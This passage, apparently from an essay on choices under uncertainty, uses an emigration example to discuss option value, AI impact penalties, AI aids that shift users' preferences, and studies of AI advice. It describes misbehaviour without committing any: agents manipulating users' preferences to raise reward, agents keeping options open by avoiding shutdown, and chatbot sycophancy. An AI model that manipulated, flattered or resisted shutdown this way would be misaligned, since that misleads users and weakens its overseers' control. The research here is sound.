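These sums leave out some weaknesses of trials. The first months in a new country may be much better or worse than the years that follow. A trial also protects Ana only if she would be willing to end it, and she might instead drift into staying, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. If living abroad changes what she values, she will judge the trial by somewhat different values from those she started with. For some choices, such as parenthood, a trial is hardly possible.

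### Limits of the irreversibility effect

The irreversibility effect is the finding that the prospect of learning favours the more flexible choice. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reports that Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise linearly. In many other decisions, people choose an amount, such as how much to save or how large a house to buy, and each extra unit may matter less than the last.

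In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a condition for whether the prospect of better information raises or lowers the best first choice. Let J(a, q) be the highest payoff a person can expect after choosing an amount a and then forming beliefs q. Better information can move those beliefs further in either direction. If the slope of J with respect to a is convex in q, meaning that it curves upwards as beliefs change, the prospect of better information raises the best choice of a. If the slope is concave, it lowers it. The condition does not guarantee that the best choice moves in the more flexible direction.

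Epstein's savings example shows how the effect can fail. A person saves this year and will learn next year what return later savings will earn. Saving more now leaves more choices open, so the irreversibility effect implies that someone who expects to learn should save more. But a person who strongly prefers to spend about the same every year may save less, because they know the information will help them use their savings better and they spend some of that gain now. Narain and colleagues argue that the effect holds more widely than Epstein thought and that the exceptions are rather special. Their simulations suggest that the effect fails here because the person wants even spending, not because they are averse to risk.

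Salanié and Treich (2009), however, prove in *Option Value and Flexibility* that for most ways of specifying people's preferences, the prospect of better information has no consistent effect on the first choice. The classical result depends on treating reversal as impossible. If reversal is possible at a cost that rises gradually, the effect can disappear, even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest example. Salanié and Treich explain that people who expect to be well informed also expect to make fewer mistakes, so they have less reason to avoid a first choice that makes mistakes costly. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, also conclude that the general advice to preserve flexibility has a weak economic basis.

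Ana's choice is all or nothing and she can't return, so the original result applies to her. But a decision aid shouldn't apply that result to every choice that is hard to reverse. If Ana could come home after a failed move at a cost of K, moving now would be worth 75 − K/2 and waiting would still be worth 70. She should then wait if K is more than 10 and move now if it is less.

### Not knowing what one will want

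In these examples Ana waits to learn a fact. She might also wait to find out what she wants. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, from which a person will later pick one item. On a simple view, a menu is worth as much as its best item, so someone who prefers steak to salad gains nothing from a menu that offers both. Kreps allowed two items together to be worth more than either alone, as they would be for someone who doesn't know which they will feel like eating. He showed that people whose choices between menus meet certain conditions behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes:

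value of a menu = sum over possible tastes of (probability of the taste × utility of the menu's best item for that taste)

Ana might think it equally likely that in a year she will want adventure or a settled life.

| | Value if she comes to want adventure | Value if she comes to want a settled life |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 80 | 20 |
| Stay | 40 | 60 |

Committing now to either option is worth 50. Keeping both open is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70, even though she won't have learned anything about the firm or the country. The 70 assumes that the two columns share a scale, which was already hard to establish for her present and later selves.

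An aid can't recover both halves of this table from what Ana would give up to keep her options open. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models of this kind can't separate a person's future tastes from their beliefs about how likely those tastes are. Halving the probability of the adventurous taste and doubling its numbers leaves its contribution unchanged, and the other taste's numbers can be rescaled to offset its new probability. So her choices might mean that she will probably want adventure a little, or that she has a small chance of wanting it very much. To tell these apart, the aid would have to ask her how likely she thinks each taste is.

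Kreps later applied the model to unforeseen events, so it can also cover the surprises in Ana's catch-all entry. Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, suggest testing how well a plan works when there is new information about the uncertainties a person has listed, as a clue to how well it might work for those nobody has thought of. They also warn that no plan can be flexible enough for everything, and that the most flexible option doesn't always have the highest expected utility.

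A larger menu can also be worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model so that a person can sometimes prefer commitment. Ana could therefore want both flexibility about where to live and a binding trust for her father without being inconsistent.

### Whether openness is neutral between selves

If people come to value the life they are living, waiting a year to decide whether to go abroad favours staying, because Ana will spend that year at home, with its friendships and routines. Keeping the option open may seem fair to her later self, since she doesn't impose her present values, but that later self would not be impartial between staying and leaving.

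Some benefits also depend on giving up the freedom to leave. Neighbours and colleagues are more likely to put effort into their relationships with Ana if they expect her to stay, and she may make more effort with them if she isn't watching for something better. Chang argues that people can give themselves reasons by committing to an option. On this view, someone who keeps every option open never gets those reasons.

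Some evidence of this comes from marriage. The economist Betsey Stevenson reported in 2007 that newly married couples in American states that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent were less likely to support a spouse through education or to have children. But Stevenson and Justin Wolfers had found the year before that such laws were followed by fewer suicides among women and less domestic violence, so easier divorce wasn't necessarily bad for people. The right to leave can improve a relationship even for people who never use it, and it matters most to those in bad relationships.

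Suppose Ana could freely come home, but a successful life abroad would be worth less because she never quite settled. With a 50% chance of success, the freedom to return would still be worth having unless it reduced the value of success from 100 to below 60. With a 90% chance, the irreversible move would be better if that value fell below about 96. Keeping options open is therefore most valuable when a person has serious doubts, and it may do more harm than good once those doubts have gone.

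### Satisfaction with changeable and final choices

Being able to change one's mind may also make one like the result less. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, had photography students choose which of their own prints to keep. Some could change their minds afterwards and others couldn't. Students expected this to make no difference to how much they liked the prints, but those who could change their minds liked them less. In further studies, the chance to revise a choice interfered with the mental processes that normally make people happier with what they have chosen, yet most participants wanted that chance.

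Experiments published in 2011 by the psychologist Lottie Bullens and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism for Gilbert and Ebert's result. People who had made a reversible decision kept thinking about it, which left them with less working memory for other tasks. These experiments did not repeat the photography study, however, and it would take studies of much larger choices to show whether people who can return from abroad are less content there. A bad job in a country one can't leave may also be harder to come to like than a photographic print.

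The finding concerns the freedom to reverse a choice after making it, whereas Ana would gain from waiting because she could learn more before she chooses. So even if the finding holds for big decisions, it isn't a reason for her to move now. She could wait for the news and then treat her decision as final.

The finding makes people's later satisfaction weaker evidence that they chose well. If emigrants who can't return talk themselves into liking their new lives, many of them would report being happy whether or not moving had been the better option. Their happiness is still real, and a decision aid should count it as part of the value of moving, but their happiness doesn't show that they would have been less happy at home.

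### Penalties for lost options in AI

Some AI researchers have tried to make systems avoid closing off options even when nobody has specified which ones matter. The problem arose with agents trained on a narrow reward. An agent rewarded only for reaching a place quickly may push a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it, because the reward gives the box no value.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed subtracting a penalty based on relative reachability. It measures how much harder an agent's action has made it to reach other states of the world, compared with a baseline in which the agent did nothing:

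penalty = average over states of max(reachability from baseline − reachability now, 0)

The baseline matters because many irreversible changes happen without the agent's involvement. An agent penalised for every irreversible change might stop a person from eating their lunch. With a badly chosen baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent had done nothing.

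Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2019, measures options by what the agent could achieve with them. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty = sum over goals of |attainable value after acting − attainable value after doing nothing|

Because the formula ignores the direction of the change, it also discourages the agent from gaining power. In small grid worlds, even randomly generated goals were enough to prevent many side effects. In 2020, Turner and colleagues got similar results with a single random goal in a more complex game.

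The auxiliary goals, like the possible future tastes in Kreps's model, stand in for wants that nobody can yet specify. But option value comes from choices Ana might make later, whereas these penalties apply to a lost option even if she would never use it. An adviser trained with a heavy penalty would tend to recommend staying even if Ana had a 99% chance of success and no wish to return. The formulas don't determine how much weight the penalty gets, so someone has to decide.

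Later work drew attention to whose options are kept open. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a range of simplified environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its own options open, for example by avoiding being switched off. An AI system that does this could endanger the people it is supposed to help. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues had trained assistants to increase a person's influence over what happens next, without first inferring the person's goal. Products that act for users have mostly relied on a simpler safeguard, which is to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, released in 2025, was designed to do this before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. A confirmation box gives the user one more chance to stop but no new information, so it would help Ana only if she already had a reason to say no.

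## When the decision aid changes what people want

A decision aid can score well by changing what Ana wants, as well as by finding out what she wants. If she has to choose today, moving is worth 55 to her and staying 50, so an aid that takes her preferences as they are can score at most 55. Suppose the aid instead tells her to stay, then spends a year reminding her how lonely emigrants can be and how lucky she is to live near her father, until staying is worth 80 to her on the same scale. If its designers score it by her satisfaction at the end of the year, it gets 80 without finding her a better option.

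A decision aid can change what people want without anyone intending it. An AI system that learns by trial and error repeats whatever raised its score, whether that helped the person or only made the person easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant learned to maximise her future satisfaction, it might find that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request. Her case resembles the adaptive preferences described earlier, except that the assistant causes the change in her preferences.

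### A model in which preferences can change

AI researchers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. In state s, the system takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ with some probability and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises its expected total reward over a number of steps, called its horizon. The reward function R stays the same throughout.

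Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward model has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. Each θ covers everything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that taking action a in world state s and cognitive state θ leads to s′ and θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can score high under one θ and low under another.

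Sometimes one policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, and the aid should follow it. When there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide whose scores count.

Their main example is Bob, who can be in a natural state or an influenced one. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state or keeps him there, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural state. Bob scores an exposure at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. If doing nothing scores 0 and each exposure gets the score Bob gives it at the time, n exposures in a row total

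−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

This is −100 after one exposure, zero after two and positive from the third. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. In his natural state, he would want the system never to show him such content, even if he later came to like it.

Most people will side with the natural Bob, although the scores give no reason to prefer him. If the system instead offered piano practice, which Bob hates at first and then loves, the scores could be exactly the same, yet many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective sometimes can't be determined from the formal model alone.

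### Eight possible objectives

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives an aid could have when preferences change. Three of them resemble current or plausible training methods. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Developers who first learned a person's preferences and then trained a system to satisfy them over long conversations would be using something like initial reward.

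| Objective | What the aid maximises | Why it is attractive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the person's preferences at that step | Whoever lives through a moment seems the right judge of it | Changing the person can pay, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Every step's score by the preferences the person ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier preferences count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays even over one step |
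| Initial reward | Every step's score by the preferences the person starts with | The aid seems to gain nothing by changing them | It can lock people into old preferences, or lead them into a life they come to dislike |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step's score by the preferences the person would have had without the aid | People can change in their own way | The aid can't help them improve on that course, and influence can still pay |
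| Constrained real-time reward | The real-time score, using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would without the aid | It excludes influence by definition | It excludes good influence too, and often leaves only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The next step's score alone | The aid can't gain by shaping later preferences | Some influence pays within one step, and the aid can't plan |
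| Privileged reward | Every step's score by one set of preferences that someone considers correct | It works if that person chooses well | Someone has to choose, and the aid may still lead people away from the chosen preferences |
| Unambiguous desirability | No single total; the policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every reachable set of preferences | No version of the person has reason to wish the aid away | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

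Initial reward can reinforce harmful preferences a person already has, even though it seems safe because the aid gets no credit for pleasing a changed person. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the aid learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will try to steer him back to them. Asking him again every few months may not help, since by then he may repeat that he wants more. A therapy chatbot could fail in a similar way by encouraging the unhealthy patterns of thought that a client endorsed at the first session.

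Optimizing initial reward can also give the aid an incentive to change the person's preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each further step at −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will still make him a poet and keep encouraging him indefinitely. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

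Derek did want this life, even if it meant giving up his happiness, so it isn't obvious that the assistant wrongs him by getting him started. Keeping him in it for decades after he has stopped wanting it is harder to defend.

### Short and long planning horizons

Designers can sometimes prevent influence by keeping an aid's horizon short. An aid with a horizon of one or two steps would gain nothing by influencing Bob, and a system trained over five steps can't learn a kind of influence that takes ten. Influence also tends to lower reward at first, and a short horizon leaves no time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the aid can earn a higher average reward after the change than it could without it, then under real-time reward it has an incentive to cause the change whenever its horizon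 is long enough.

But some kinds of influence raise the score at first and lower it later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. Suppose honest recommendations score 6 at every step, while clickbait scores 10 at the first step and 3 at each later one. Clickbait has the higher total after one step (10 to 6) and after two (13 to 12), but the lower total after three (16 to 18). Lengthening the horizon from two steps to three would stop this system from using clickbait, but would make the other system start influencing Bob. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. No single horizon prevents every kind of influence, and designers rarely know in advance which kinds will emerge in their system.

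### Requiring every self to agree

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They don't try to define legitimate influence. Instead, they require that every set of preferences the person could reach rates the aid's policy π at least as highly as the policy π₀ of doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the aid should pick one that can't be made better for one θ without being made worse for another. This allows some influence on preferences. For example, a tutor could change what a student enjoys if the student would approve of the change under both the old tastes and the new ones.

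Bob's aid can only do nothing, because his natural preferences rule out any exposure. Ana's aid would be nearly as restricted. Suppose she now prefers to stay but would prefer life abroad once she had lived there. If she would stay without the aid, her present preferences rule out advice to move. If she would move without it, perhaps under pressure from her family, her later preferences rule out advice to stay. The aid could still suggest options like the trust for her father, which both her present and later selves prefer to staying.

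Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise this proposal because doing nothing always passes and would probably be the recommendation in many real cases. It is harmless by itself that doing nothing always passes, since the aid must choose something better if anything better passes. The problem is that an option fails if it is unacceptable under any reachable θ, including one that only manipulation would produce. A version of Ana whom nobody should ever bring about could therefore block advice that all her likelier selves would welcome.

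It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing for an adviser. If Ana asks a chatbot whether to move and it declines to answer, she may take the refusal as a warning. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is hard to define. They also assume that the aid knows every reachable θ and how each action would change the person, so real systems would face a harder task. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

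### Limiting influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences. They describe preferences as having four layers, which are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. All four change over time, and people form them partly through the tools they use. The designers' task is then to keep the influence within limits. In their framework, the aid maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being over a whole period, subject to five constraints:

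1. It must not create too much conflict between the layers, for example by encouraging Ana to earn more for her family in a job that leaves her no time for them.
2. At the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
3. It must not shift preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
4. It must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
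5. The less certain it is of what the person wants, the more it should favour keeping their options open.

The framework separates a person's beliefs from their preferences, which Carroll and colleagues combine in θ. An aid could therefore freely correct Ana's mistaken belief about the firm's finances but be more careful about changing how much she cares about her career. The framework also separates what the system does from how its designers present it, so they can trace a shift in preferences to an algorithm or to the layout of a screen. It also allows baselines other than inaction. For educational software, the baseline could be the change a human tutor would cause.

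Kanwal and Tran leave most of the difficult choices open, including how to measure conflict between layers, which baseline to use and how much influence to allow. They present the five constraints as one reasonable set and haven't tested them. The second constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because it relies on the preferences the person ends up with, and Bob would end up quite satisfied. The fourth would probably protect him, since conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate. It wouldn't protect Ana from the aid that made her content to stay by telling her true stories about lonely emigrants. Only the limit on total influence might stop that aid, and the designers would have to decide where to set it.

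The formula for that limit can also miss influence because it compares a person's average preferences under the aid with their average preferences under the baseline. If an aid were equally likely to make Ana much more or much less adventurous, her average preferences might not change, and the measured influence would be zero.

### Assistants that hold people to their past preferences

An aid can also influence people by keeping them as they are. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, in a society whose conditions keep changing. Each person has a set of values V, represented as a point in a space of 60 dimensions. The assistant has a model M of those values, which it updates from what the person valued recently. A third point, E, represents the values that would serve the person best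 in current conditions. Leaving out friends and random variation, the values change at each step as follows:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how quickly the person adapts to conditions, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person back towards that model. If conditions change at a steady speed, the person ends up trailing behind them by a fixed number of steps:

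lag = (α + λ) / (λw)

With the default settings of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, a person whose assistant exerts no pull is 20 steps behind. A pull of 0.1 increases the lag to 40 steps, and a pull of 0.4 to 100. In the model, people do worse the further they are from E, so a stronger pull always lowers their utility. It also slows their recovery from sudden changes. After an extreme change, people with strongly anchored assistants stayed badly adapted but kept using them, because people in the model stop using an assistant only when it no longer matches their own values, and an assistant can match those values well while both are out of date.

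Faster updating shortens the lag considerably. At λ = 0.5, a pull of 0.1 produces a lag of only 24 steps. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest weakening the pull whenever the person has fallen behind, though a real assistant would need some indirect sign of this because it can't observe E. They connect their result with Pettigrew's weighted average of selves, since an assistant that learns only from the past gives future selves no weight.

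The result depends heavily on the assumption that a person's values should be at E. If utility falls with distance from E, anything that slows people's movement towards it must make them worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some social changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an anchor might then protect people. Suppose Ana moves to a country where few people support their parents, and her assistant keeps reminding her that she once wanted to send her father money. In the model, the reminders would lower her utility, but the Ana who considered setting up a trust would have been grateful for them. The simulations therefore show how an assistant could hold someone back, but they can't show when doing so would be right.

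### Nudges that create their own approval

The question of what makes influence legitimate also arises in the older debate about nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or making it much more expensive or difficult to choose, as when a cafeteria lists its healthy dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) takes this to mean that the person would be glad of the nudge afterwards, given all the evidence, enough time and no errors of reasoning. The person must be glad of the nudge as well as the choice, so the test can protect people who would rather make their own mistakes.

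*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. In the second, a nudge helps people overcome a self-control problem. In the third, people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or the nudge shapes the preferences by which they later judge it. In this third kind of case, testing whether people are better off by their own judgment doesn't identify one nudge as the right one. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) draws the same conclusion about transformative experiences, since people may be happy whichever option they choose.

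Pettigrew develops their objection with two invented cases, in which a government nudges a childless person to adopt. If the person doesn't adopt, their values stay the same.

| | Value of a childless life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

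The happy parent will be glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. But the nudge went against the person's values at the time and created the values that now lead them to approve of it. The test could instead require approval both before and after. The happy parent's nudge would then fail, but the unhappy parent's would pass, because that person prefers parenthood at both times, even though the nudge takes them from a life worth 120 to the person living it to one worth 12.

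Pettigrew keeps the requirement of approval at both times but applies it to the weighted average of a person's selves instead of to their values at each moment. If the present self has three quarters of the weight, life as a parent scores

happy parent: 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38

unhappy parent: 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99

A childless life scores 12 in the first case and 120 in the second. The second nudge therefore fails, while the first passes before the adoption and also passes afterwards if the person then gives more weight to their new self than to their old one.

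This gives a more sensible answer about the unhappy parent, but it is surprisingly permissive about the happy one. Before the adoption, the nudge passes even if the later self gets only a little over a thirtieth of the weight, because that self values parenthood so highly. An aid could exploit this by making people extremely enthusiastic. With three quarters of the weight on the natural Bob, exposing him to conspiracy theories scores −50 and fails. It would pass if the aid could make him enthusiastic enough to score the exposures above 300. Pettigrew can reply that people may give less weight to selves they find alien, and none to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. The person's own weights are then the main protection, so an adviser has to find out what they are.

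People rarely discuss such weights, and many have never settled on any. Pettigrew thinks a nudge can still be legitimate if there is strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favour it. Without that evidence, he thinks it is wrong for a government to nudge someone into new values. His reason is that governments are too powerful to trust with shaping what citizens want, which is also why they shouldn't put party propaganda in schools. He doesn't appeal to autonomy, because on one common account people are autonomous if they endorse their values on reflection, and the happy parent does. He suggests that his argument about power may also apply to any other actor with great power over a person's life. A company whose assistant advises hundreds of millions of people seems to fit that description.

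### Choosing AI after talking to AI

Experiments on emotional support offer some evidence that using an AI system can change what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whichever partner people had first chosen.

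Most of the gap seems to come from the conversations with people. Among participants who talked to an AI, the share choosing AI rose only slightly, from about 68% to 70.1%. Among those who talked to a person, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The comparison is rough because the second question concerned a future experience, but it suggests that a short conversation with either partner can shift people's choices, and that human partners shifted them more in this experiment.

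A 28-day study with OpenAI gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants said before and after the study whether they would choose AI to talk about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
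|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% to 31.9% | 82.1% to 76.5% |

Since the group with impersonal topics hardly changed, the shift probably came from what people talked about and not just from daily use of ChatGPT. Participants also chose AI more often afterwards if it had frequently validated their feelings. That link is weaker evidence, because people who were already warming to AI may have confided in it more and so received more validation. The study also relied on what people said they would do and did not track whom they later turned to.

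Much of the change looks like learning. People who had first chosen a human talked with an AI for five minutes, then rated its emotional support as highly as people who had chosen AI had rated it beforehand. If they had simply underestimated it, their new preference is better informed, and they could reasonably approve of the change. But confiding in people also helps to build and maintain friendships. If someone confides in friends less often, those friendships may weaken, and AI may become the better option partly because the person has been using it. Shi and colleagues didn't measure this. They suggest that an AI system could encourage users in emotional conversations to also contact people they know. Doing so could lower the system's score if it is scored on how often users come back.

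## How people use AI advice on major life decisions

People already ask chatbots questions like Ana's. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether to take a job and whether to move halfway across the world. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier found that in 37,657 of these, or about 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives.

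More than half of these conversations with Claude concerned health (27%) or careers (26%). Relationships made up 12% and personal finance 11%. The classifier sorted conversations by topic, so the figures don't show how many involved a major decision. A career question could be about emigrating or about how to word an email to a manager. In 22% of cases, people mentioned that they had also sought help elsewhere, such as from family or professionals. Others said they were asking an AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Claude's users are not representative of the population, and the transcripts rarely show what people did next.

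### Whether people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers recruited 2,302 people who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

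In eight of the conditions, participants discussed a personal problem. These conditions covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions emphasised safety, whether they called for specific and actionable advice, and whether the chatbot received the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control condition, participants talked about a hobby or interest.

About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about their hobbies but also received suggestions. Most of the 75.6% may therefore reflect a general willingness to try what a chatbot suggests, or to report having tried it. The trial had no human advisers, so it can't show whether people follow AI advice more readily than a friend's.

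Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two settings made no reliable difference. People were also more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which suggests they weren't only looking for confirmation, though the researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was.

In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, more than 60% of people said they had followed the AI's advice even when the stakes were high or very high, which is the result most relevant to a decision like Ana's. The researchers measured the stakes by having GPT-4o rate the most important piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out, then combining the three ratings. They concluded that people don't rely on AI any less when more depends on it.

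The evidence for this is weaker for irreversible choices. The best estimate was that people followed advice slightly less often as the stakes rose, although the data were also compatible with no change. Advice could score high on stakes because it was important and slow to carry out, even if the person could easily abandon it. The rating instructions listed moving and changing jobs as only moderately hard to reverse, which is true for most people but not for Ana. Most participants asked about fairly low-stakes issues, and few people would emigrate for good within three weeks of a conversation.

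### Whether the advice helped

People who discussed a problem gained no lasting well-being compared with a control group who chatted about a hobby. They felt slightly worse than the control group immediately after the conversation, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the control group. People who were already prepared to change something may have been more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better.

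The researchers found no sign of widespread harm. Symptoms of depression or anxiety got noticeably worse for about 6 to 8% of people in each condition. But a second AI model checked each message and blocked harmful advice. Without that filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Ordinary chatbots may lack such a filter, so this is not evidence that their advice is equally safe.

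Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The control group could have done the same, so these errors probably don't explain the whole 16-percentage-point gap. "Following" advice can also mean very different things, since someone who updated a CV and someone who resigned could both say yes.

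A single conversation can't show what happens when someone consults a chatbot for months. By then the chatbot may have far more information about the person than the ones in this trial had, so its advice could have more influence. Three weeks is also too short to judge a major decision, because someone who rightly leaves a secure job may well be miserable for the first month.

### Advice that agrees too readily

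AI advice is less useful if it mostly tells people what they want to hear. Researchers call this excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report a test using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

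The published paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people, and the earlier version describes two of them. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to approve or disapprove of what they had done. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

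| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

In the second experiment, the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Because this chatbot was not neutral, the experiment can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. The results do show that a chatbot's stance can affect how people see their own conduct, and that people prefer a chatbot that sides with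 them.

Suppose Ana has a 50% chance of a successful move and hints to a chatbot that she would like to go. The chatbot tends to agree with its users, so it tells her to go 90% of the time if the move would go well and 80% of the time if it would go badly. If it tells her to go, her chance of success rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, and the value of moving rises from 55 to 57.6. If it tells her to stay, her chance of success drops to one in three and the value of moving drops to 40, so she should stay. An agreeable chatbot's advice is useful mainly when it disagrees with her, but she can't interpret its answer properly unless she knows how agreeable it is.

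Chatbots agree too readily on some subjects more than others. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic used a classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under pressure and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. The rate of sycophancy was 18% when users challenged Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. Users challenged Claude most often about relationships, where it usually had only one side of the story.

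Anthropic then wrote practice scenarios based on the ways people had pressed Claude to change its mind, and used them to train its next models. To test the new models, it had them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the previous model, Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had changed too, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios. Another Claude model graded the conversations, and staff checked only a small number by hand.

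### Regret in real conversations

Some people tell the chatbot that they wish they hadn't listened to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They were studying what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

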